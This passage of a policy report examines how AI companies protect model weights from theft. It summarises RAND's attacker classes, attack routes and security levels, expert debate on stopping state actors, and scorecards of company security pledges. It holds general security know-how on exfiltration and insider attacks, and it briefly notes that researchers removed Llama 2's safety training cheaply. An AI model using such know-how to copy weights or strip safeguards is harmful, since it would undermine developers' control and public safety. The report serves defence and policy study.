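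### From company property to national security

The companies' reasons for guarding weights changed gradually over these two years. In July 2023, they promised the White House that they would treat weights as intellectual property. That promise did not mention national security, although the government's introduction to the document did. A few days later, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "upend economic and national security affairs within and among nation-states", and called for security far beyond what was normal for commercial technology.

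Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave different reasons for protecting model weights at different AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic did not believe that possessing Claude 2 or a similar model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, so at ASL-2 it protected weights as property, in keeping with its earlier promise. At ASL-3 it protected them because a thief could use them to do harm. In October, the British government asked companies about security and similarly warned that weights could be misused "to cause harm". In its reply, Meta promised to protect its core intellectual property.

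In 2024, OpenAI still wrote mainly about the value of model weights. It said developers might want to protect weights because these "embody the power and potential" of the algorithms, data and computing used to create them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*.

The reason for securing a model affects how much security is worth buying. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its owner $100 million and the public $1 billion, and a new safeguard would cost $5 million and make theft one percentage point less likely. The safeguard would save the owner $1 million on average, so a company protecting only its property would not buy it. It would save the owner and the public a combined $11 million on average, so a company or government trying to prevent all the harm would buy it. If the risk to the public is large enough, even very expensive security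 is worthwhile.

Developers drew different conclusions from concerns about national security, and Meta used them to argue for publishing weights. These concerns also did not immediately produce security against foreign governments. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 measures to stop groups without state backing, and aimed only to make theft expensive for states. None of the companies claimed in these documents to have reached RAND's highest security level, which is meant to protect against the most capable states.

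Commercial plans can also make model weights harder to protect. In 2025, OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help foreign governments build data centres and use its models. OpenAI promised that nobody would gain access "without our direct approval", and that it would review each deployment because some advanced models might be too risky for certain locations. These precautions are sensible, but if OpenAI runs its models in more countries, it will have to protect weights in more buildings, some of them under the physical control of governments that might want a copy.

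## Expert analysis of what it would take to stop weight theft

Developers had listed many security measures by early 2024, but outsiders could not easily tell which attackers those measures would stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) matched five classes of attacker to five levels of security. It concluded that developers could adopt most of the urgent measures within about a year, but that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. Much of the analysis rests on the judgement of 32 experts, who largely agreed about criminals but disagreed about states.

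### Five classes of attacker

RAND published an interim version in 2023 and the full report in May 2024. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs, and four more had worked at such companies. The rest were six government national security staff, six security industry specialists and two experts on insider threats. The company staff knew how developers work, and the government staff knew of state operations that they could not describe in public.

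Nevo and colleagues first sorted attackers by the resources behind a single operation:

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
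| Standard state operations | 100, including spies and burglars as well as hackers | A year | Up to $10 million |
| Top-priority state operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful at top priority. An insider has far less money than a crime syndicate but may already have access to the weights. Nevo and colleagues group insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences overlap only partly.

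### The 38 routes to the weights

The team then listed 38 ways to steal weights, or to get closer to them, in nine categories:

| Category | Number | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting flaws in software |
| Stolen credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, guessing passwords, widening existing access |
| Attacks on the access system | 4 | Flaws or deliberate backdoors in the system that checks who may enter |
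| Ways around the main defences | 3 | Wrong settings, poorly guarded extra copies |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Flaws in machine learning software, query extraction |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, side channels |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from entering a building to a military takeover |
| Suppliers | 3 | Compromised equipment, code or contractors |
| People | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing an agent in a job |

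Only five of the 38 attack methods are specific to AI. The others are familiar from ordinary crime and espionage, and the team found real cases of the vast majority. In most cases, a company vulnerable to just one of them could lose its weights, so excellent software security does not make up for an unguarded data centre.

The experts helped to score how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. These are some of the scores:

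| Method | Amateurs | Opportunists | Syndicates and insiders | Standard state | Top-priority state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tricking staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a poorly guarded copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the full table, top-priority state operations score 5 on 20 of the 38 methods, standard state operations on nine, and syndicates and insiders on two. Amateurs and opportunists never score 5.

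For these figures, the experts usually assumed that the target was an average technology company with basic security. They also counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. The figures therefore do not measure the chance of a successful theft from a frontier developer.

### Five levels of security

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker and includes all the measures from the levels below it:

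| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, a log of access to the weights, software updates within weeks |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, break-in tests by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few central copies, interfaces that resist copying, approval by two people, an insider-threat programme |
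| SL4 | Most standard state operations | Isolated storage, limits on output built into the hardware, no phones near the machines |
| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, very few trusted suppliers |

From SL3 upwards, a company also needs independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Nevo and colleagues define a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" stop the attacker, but a system at SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

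The most important step from SL2 to SL3 may be the copy-resistant interface. Since few staff need to read the whole weight file, a company can let the others use the model through software that accepts a question and returns only the answer. Researchers who need more freedom can run their own code on a machine that releases very little data, or work in a sealed room with no outside connection and no storage devices.

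RAND gives the example of a researcher who is allowed to take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take 83 years. But RAND suggests allowing up to 50 such accounts, and an attacker who controlled all of them would need only 20 months. Quantising the weights from 16 bits to 4 would cut that to five months. A company therefore has to limit the combined output of all accounts. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its full size.

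### Rating a laboratory from 2023

Suppose a laboratory had everything in SL1 and SL2, plus the controls that Anthropic said in July 2023 it was putting in place. Those were two-party control with time-limited access, and the software standards SSDF and SLSA. RAND's lists place these controls at three different levels:

| Control | Where it appears in RAND's levels |
| --- | --- |
| SSDF | SL2 |
| A second person's approval, no permanent access | SL3 |
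| SLSA, if applied at its third level to all software | SL4 |

The laboratory would still be at SL2 without the copy-resistant interface, because a company reaches a level only when it has all the measures in it. If the access that a colleague approves includes reading the weight file, the engineer can copy it, and the colleague has no control over what the engineer does next. At one gigabit per second, copying a 140-gigabyte model takes about 19 minutes.

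With a copy-resistant interface, the engineer could use the model under the same approval but could not take it. The laboratory would then need the other SL3 measures, including an insider-threat programme and a second independent layer of defence.

This rating covers only the controls Anthropic published, and its post was never a full inventory. Two months later, the company included controlled interfaces in its requirements for more dangerous models. RAND also warns against using the levels as a compliance test, since a company may reach the same goal by other means. But a laboratory that lets people read the weights directly would need another way to stop an approved user from copying them.

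### What developers could do soon

RAND recommended eight urgent measures and judged that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented them:

- a security plan that deals specifically with theft of the weights
- fewer storage places, all monitored
- fewer people with access
- interfaces that resist copying
- insider-threat programmes
- several layers of defence
- realistic attacks by skilled outside testers
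- confidential computing

Confidential computing resembles the trusted computing that OpenAI proposed in May 2024, which lets only authorised chips decrypt the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was valuable, but in mid-2024 the versions for AI chips were not ready for everyday use and did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip. The other seven measures depend more on money and management than on new technology.

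Stopping the most capable states would take longer, perhaps five years. RAND wanted work to begin soon on physical limits on how much data can leave a site, hardware that runs a model without revealing its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research. It doubted that companies would do this work unprompted, and thought that reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

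RAND did not assign a level to any company. It noted only that many organisations already had many of the measures, especially those from the lower levels.

### How far to trust the estimates

The feasibility scores look more precise than they are. Nevo and colleagues call them a "center of mass" of expert opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. They saw draft scores and met in workshops. This would have corrected some mistakes but may have drawn them towards the group's view.

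The number of methods that only states can carry out is eight in the main text, "about a dozen" in the summary and nine in the table of scores.

When an expert called an attack infeasible but there were known cases of it, the team overruled the expert. This was sensible, but it could only correct experts who overestimated the difficulty of an attack. A lack of known cases would not refute an expert who called an attack easy, because the victims may not have noticed it.

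The cut-off for assigning measures is also lenient toward the defender. A level includes protection against a method only if the corresponding attacker scores above 1, but a score of 1 can mean any chance of success up to 20 percent. If ten groups tried independently and each had a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance, which would also score 1, it would be about 10 percent.

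The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed over details of SL3. For SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

Companies could test the estimates for criminals and insiders directly by giving ten experienced professionals several months, $1 million and an employee's login, and seeing whether they reach the weights. RAND recommends a similar test at SL3, with testers who can also see the system's design and code. One failed attempt would not prove much, since even three teams in a row would all fail one time in eight if each had a 50 percent chance of success.

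Nobody can stage a billion-dollar operation as a test, so evidence about the most capable states has to come from detected attacks, leaks and declassified files. Many national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the public never learns of most such operations. The public record also omits failures that stayed secret, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

The distillation scores may be the easiest to check against events. The experts gave even standard state operations only a 20 to 40 percent chance of success, though they agreed all the AI-specific scores were very uncertain. If the US agencies' 2026 accusations are right, collecting a model's answers was easier than the scores might suggest. But the agencies did not claim anyone had produced a working copy, so the scores could still be right about theft.

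### Whether companies can stop a state

Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic's security team in 2022 and runs the research group Palisade, guessed in February 2024 that most developers were between SL2 and SL3 (*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). He thought they needed SL5 because the most capable states would probably make leading AI companies a priority target.

He based this partly on past thefts. Chinese hackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter by first breaking into less secure contractors. They also stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, although the government had strong reasons to protect them. Even Lapsus$, a group made up mostly of teenagers, got into Nvidia by tricking people and stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords.

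His other argument was about money. Ladish estimated that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. If two rivals had equal budgets and only one paid for SL5, the other could spend 50 percent more on everything else. He expected commercial incentives to get companies to SL3, and perhaps some of them to SL4, but no further. He acknowledged that both figures were guesses, and a much lower cost would weaken the argument considerably.

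Ladish nevertheless called the problem one of the most tractable in AI safety, because solving it requires no new basic science. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time staff to a few dozen people in two years.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied to people more pessimistic than Ladish. The people he calls "security doomers" think that companies cannot stop a sophisticated state, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He takes their arguments seriously. An attacker has to succeed only once, and the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost about $1 billion. A company whose rivals are a few months behind cannot accept measures that halve its speed or drive its researchers away. American developers also cannot require security clearances for everyone, because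 they depend on many foreign researchers.

Brundage expects companies to lose many of their research secrets and would concentrate on protecting the weights instead. Like RAND, he reasons that the files are enormous and few people need to read them. He wants data centres whose cables carry only approved kinds of data, and would require several people to consent before any weights leave.

He points to two successes. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, and companies protect the secret keys behind internet encryption while billions of people rely on them every day. The keys are the better comparison because, like model weights, they are constantly used by people who never see them. But a key is tiny and performs one narrow task inside a small device, while a frontier model occupies many servers, answers almost any question and changes often. The comparison makes it plausible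 that a company could offer a model widely and keep its weights secret, but it doesn't suggest that this would be cheap.

Ladish gives examples of failures and Brundage gives examples of successes, and neither set is representative. But both think the problem is solvable, and neither expects companies to solve it alone. Brundage wants governments and charities to fund research on confidential computing and publish secure designs that any developer could use, so that each company does not have to bear the full cost.

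Complete security may also be unnecessary. Brundage aims to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. By that standard, defences that forced a thief to spend $100 million would have been enough for GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, if the thief could get the chips and engineers to train a rival. A state that could not get them might pay far more. Even an imperfect defence could make a state choose another target, which is a reply to the experts who thought no system could seriously hinder a top state.

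Brundage rejects the further objection that distillation makes guarding weights pointless. He argues that distilled models have not matched the best originals, so some attackers will still want the weights themselves. The public evidence so far supports him, at least for thieves who want all of a model's abilities.

Others dispute that developers should keep model weights private at all. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a Stanford policy brief that called evidence of added risk from open models "quite limited" and valued the outside scrutiny that Llama 2's published weights allowed. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected to discussing weights "like munitions rather than a medium".

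Ladish answers the scrutiny argument by noting that his team removed Llama 2's safety training for a few hundred dollars, so publishing a dangerous model would give everyone an unrestricted version. But he also described Llama 2 as not very capable, which is close to Stanford's point about limited risk. Brundage sees large benefits in some open models and wants strict protection only for a few. The main disagreement is therefore over when a model becomes dangerous enough to keep its weights private, which better security cannot resolve.

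### Government help and research secrets

RAND later examined how government could get companies to do more. Mitch and colleagues compared four options in 2025:

| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Approval required to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
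| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The experts thought enforced standards had the best chance of protecting model weights against theft by states. These standards would need a new law providing for inspections, break-in tests by the government and the power to suspend a company's operations. Voluntary options would have to stay fairly lenient, because companies could leave if the rules became too strict. Even without new rules, the government could share intelligence about attackers and give developers access to its testers and staff vetting.

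The ratings are again expert judgements. Mitch and colleagues did not choose a best option, but they thought strict standards could be justified if frontier AI might cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones if the risks were more modest.

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the five levels to research secrets. It notes that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who stole those methods could save years of work. In the public cases at OpenAI and Google, thieves took discussions and documents containing this kind of information.

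Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44ways that knowledge of companies' methods could leak, including casual conversation and conference talks. They agree with Brundage that this knowledge is harder to protect than weights, but are more hopeful that companies can reduce the risk. Their main remedy is to divide information so that few people know a whole method. At the top two levels, this could mean restricting researchers' travel and conversations, which would seriously hinder a field that depends on exchanging ideas.

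### The levels developers have reached

More recent assessments suggest that companies have made progress against criminals but are not protected from the most capable states. In 2025, Brundage wrote that companies were doing as much as they thought they could afford, but that this would not stop sophisticated states. Some companies acknowledged that they could not yet stop such states, and others were not trying to.

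The ASL-3 rules that Anthropic put into effect in May 2025 have a goal close to SL3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 controls, but only a test could show whether they would work.

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures in the lower levels for protecting research secrets. They thought companies could probably start on the third level straight away, but might need government help with the top two.

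The European code of practice sets its minimum at almost the same level, since the attackers that every signatory must plan for closely match RAND's third class.

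## How outsiders scored the pledges

RAND did not rate individual companies, but other researchers tried to, using what the companies had published. In 2023, reviewers scored six leading developers' answers to the British government between 48 and 82 percent. A larger study in 2025 found public evidence for only 17 percent of what 16 companies had promised the White House about protecting weights, the lowest figure for any of their eight promises. Both exercises measured disclosure, so a company's score may not reflect how well it guards its weights.

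### Grades for the answers to the British government

On 27 October 2023, the British government published its list of 42 recommended practices, and six companies published their safety policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues (2023) compared the policies with the list in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge.

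Fifteen reviewers, including specialists in AI regulation and the security of language models, gave a company 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 for each it might have met and 0 for each it failed to meet. At least two people scored and checked every item. A perfect score was 84 points.

| Company | Score | Grade | Remarks on security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 82% | B | None |
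| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | None |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | "Excellent", but could show more commitment to securing weights |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Slightly less good than other companies |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Particularly strong on the physical security of data centres |
| Meta | 48% | F | One of the two areas where it lost most points |

The article puts the scores for individual practices in a separate spreadsheet and does not explain what made Microsoft's controls excellent. The reviewers wanted Microsoft to require several people to approve access to weights, as Anthropic had recommended in July. They praised Amazon for the data centres behind its whole cloud business, not for any special protection for models.

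Meta's low mark is harder to interpret because the reviewers linked it to the company's policy of publishing model weights, although Meta had promised to protect unreleased weights.

The reviewers judged how clearly each policy matched the government's list, not whether the company followed the policy. Anthropic came first although it was still putting its main controls in place. The reviewers thought it lost points on data controls because it had taken the government's question to refer only to users' data. The companies published their policies on the same day as the list, so they may not have seen the exact practices the reviewers would score them on.

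Small differences in the scores mean little. Google DeepMind led OpenAI by about one point out of 84, so one more "maybe" for OpenAI would have tied them. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a forum post about the same documents, ranked OpenAI's policy among the best and Google DeepMind's far below it.

Jeffrey Ladish, one of the reviewers, gave a low estimate of developers' security four months later. This suggests he did not think a good score for a company's policy meant the company could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

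### Three questions about weights

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the American promises. They covered the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original text that they turned into a yes-or-no question. Three dealt with weights:

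- Does the company have cybersecurity practices for its model weights?
- Does it have a programme to detect insider threats?
- Does it limit access to the weights to staff who need it?

Wang and colleagues gave a yes only if the company itself had published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024. They did not accept leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each got a yes on two of the three questions about model weights. Amazon and Google each got one, and the other 11 companies got none. Together, the 16 companies received eight of 48 possible yeses, or 16.7 percent.

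Some of the 16 companies made few models of their own, which could explain the low average. The table therefore also gives averages, calculated from the paper's scores, for the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Promise | All 16 companies | Six Forum members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watermarking and tracing AI-generated content | 92% | 100% |
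| Public reporting | 64% | 81% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% |
| Sharing information | 50% | 83% |
| Testing models for dangers | 35% | 67% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% |
| Reports of flaws by outsiders | 34% | 75% |
| Security of weights | 17% | 44% |

All eight yeses for model weight security went to Forum members, so including the other companies lowers its average. Even among the six Forum members, it scored lowest, though one more yes would have tied it with work on society's greatest challenges.

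### Two averages for the same promise

The paper has a long version and a shorter one published in a conference's proceedings. Both abstracts give 17 percent for weights. The results section of the long version gives 16.7 percent, but in the shorter version Wang and colleagues give 22.9 percent, or 11 yeses out of 48.

The three extra yeses almost certainly belong to Palantir, which sells data analysis software. In the long version's detailed tables, Palantir gets a yes on all three questions by default because, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, it did not develop frontier models. They left these yeses out of that version's totals. The tables contain 14 yeses for Palantir, but its reported score of 36.7 percent equals 11 out of 30.

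The shorter version raises the average for weights from 17 to 22.9 percent but still lists Palantir among 11 companies with zero. That count fits only the 17 percent average. If Palantir gets the three yeses, the average is 22.9 percent, but then only ten companies have zero and Palantir has a perfect score, although the text says no company does. The gap between the two averages does not reflect any difference in what the companies disclosed. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 out of 45, or 18 percent, which is probably the fairest average.

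Points given by default had a much larger effect on the score for the watermarking promise. Companies whose main models did not produce sound or images got full marks for it. Companies whose main models did averaged 84 percent, so watermarking would have ranked first anyway. But the gap between first and last place is partly due to how the researchers scored promises that did not apply.

### What a low score shows

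The companies had not promised to publish their security practices. Only one of the eight promises, on reporting what models can and cannot do, required them to tell the public anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that publishing every detail of a company's security could weaken it.

Some of the zero scores depended on which model the researchers chose. They scored each company on its flagship, which was Llama 3.3 for Meta and Nemotron-4 for Nvidia. Anyone could download the weights of both models. The two companies still had unreleased weights to protect while developing new models, but they would have had little reason to write about security in documents about models they had already released.

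Other zeros resulted from a strict standard of evidence. Meta had written that it intended to protect its weights and watch for insider threats, but the researchers gave no credit for intentions. Nvidia and Salesforce sold security services to customers but did not state that they used them to protect their own models. Amazon and Google DeepMind had told the British government that they watched for insider threats, yet only Anthropic got a yes on that question. Microsoft got a no because it had not described such a programme for its AI services, and the researchers may have held Amazon and Google to the same standard.

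OpenAI got a no on insider threats too. Beside that score, the study cites an article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". Under the study's rules, a press report was not enough for a yes, but the headline suggests OpenAI was at least recruiting for the work.

A single blog post could also raise a score. OpenAI got a yes for limiting access because it described AccessManager, the system that controls what its researchers can access, in a 2024 post. If OpenAI had built the system but not written about it, it would have scored at most one out of three.

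The scoring also required much judgement. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 percent, and the whole team then settled the rest. Agreement of 76 percent is only moderately good, because about half of the final answers were yes, and two people answering at random in that proportion would have agreed about half the time. The average for weights covers 48 answers, so changing one moves it by two percentage points.

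Wang and colleagues argue that companies could still disclose more without weakening their security. Each of the three indicators had been met by at least one company, so the others could presumably publish as much. The argument is convincing for basic facts, because a thief planning to steal a frontier model would already assume that the developer monitors its staff and would gain almost nothing from confirmation.

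The public learns little from a company's statement that it has an insider-threat programme. The company could earn a yes by truthfully reporting that the programme exists, even if the programme misses insiders, as Google's missed Linwei Ding. The number of people who can read the weights would be more informative.

The low scores are therefore good evidence that outsiders could not tell whether companies had kept their promise, but weak evidence that the companies had broken it.

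### Scorecards from 2025 and 2026

Later scorecards cover more companies and topics but give theft little attention. Only one of the 100 indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers whether a developer discloses its measures against the theft or unauthorised release of its weights.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 41 out of 100 for transparency, down 17 points from the year before. IBM, which Wang and colleagues had given no yeses on weights, came first with 95. The image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI tied for last with 14.

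The average may have fallen partly because the researchers had raised the standard for several indicators. Companies also cooperated less, with only 30 percent of those contacted agreeing to submit a report on themselves, compared with 74 percent in 2024. Anthropic was among those that did not, so the researchers compiled its answers from public sources. A company's score therefore depends partly on whether it is willing to submit a report.

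The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how responsibly companies behave as well as what they disclose. Seven experts assessed nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. They gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Alibaba and Z.ai got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

None of the index's 37 indicators is named for the security of weights. The experts could have considered it under a broader heading, such as how a company's safety framework deals with risks, but they did not grade it separately. The index covers rewards for people who report security flaws and protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, but neither would show whether an employee could copy the weights. Anthropic's C+ therefore doesn't show how well it protects Claude's weights.

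Counting documents is a fairer test of the companies' 2024 promise in Seoul to publish safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 companies had published them by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Only ten of the 16 original signatories were among them. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did not list policies from the other six: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Zhipu, by then called Z.AI, still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

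### Testing practice

Outsiders could directly test the companies' promise to let people report flaws in their systems. For *How are AI companies doing with their voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting?*, Adam Jones read the companies' reporting procedures and tested them by sending in reports. Most companies did poorly as of February 2024. A company that only listed an email address and answered its messages would have ranked in the top five.

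Jones, who tested whether a report of a flaw got through, gave Google and Nvidia perfect scores. Wang and colleagues later gave Nvidia zero on the same promise because they looked for prizes and a reward scheme covering AI systems and found neither. Both results can be right, but Jones's would have been more useful to someone who had found a flaw in an Nvidia model.

Nobody outside a company can safely test its protection of weights in this way, since an uninvited attempt to copy them would be a crime. An auditor would need the company's permission and access to its systems, and could then check:

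- how many people and programs can read the weight file
- whether any copies exist that the security team does not know about
- how often colleagues refuse a request for access under two-party control
- how long the security team takes to notice a harmless test file leaving the network

These checks could reveal a written rule that staff routinely bypass. The auditor could publish whether the company passed without explaining how its defences work, which would largely answer the objection that openness helps thieves. An audit would still cover only the systems the auditor saw at the time of the visit, and a company might limit which systems the auditor sees and when.

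By mid-2026, Anthropic's safety framework included commitments to third-party audits, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's experts recommended that Google DeepMind adopt an independent audit and that Meta set up some way to audit its framework.
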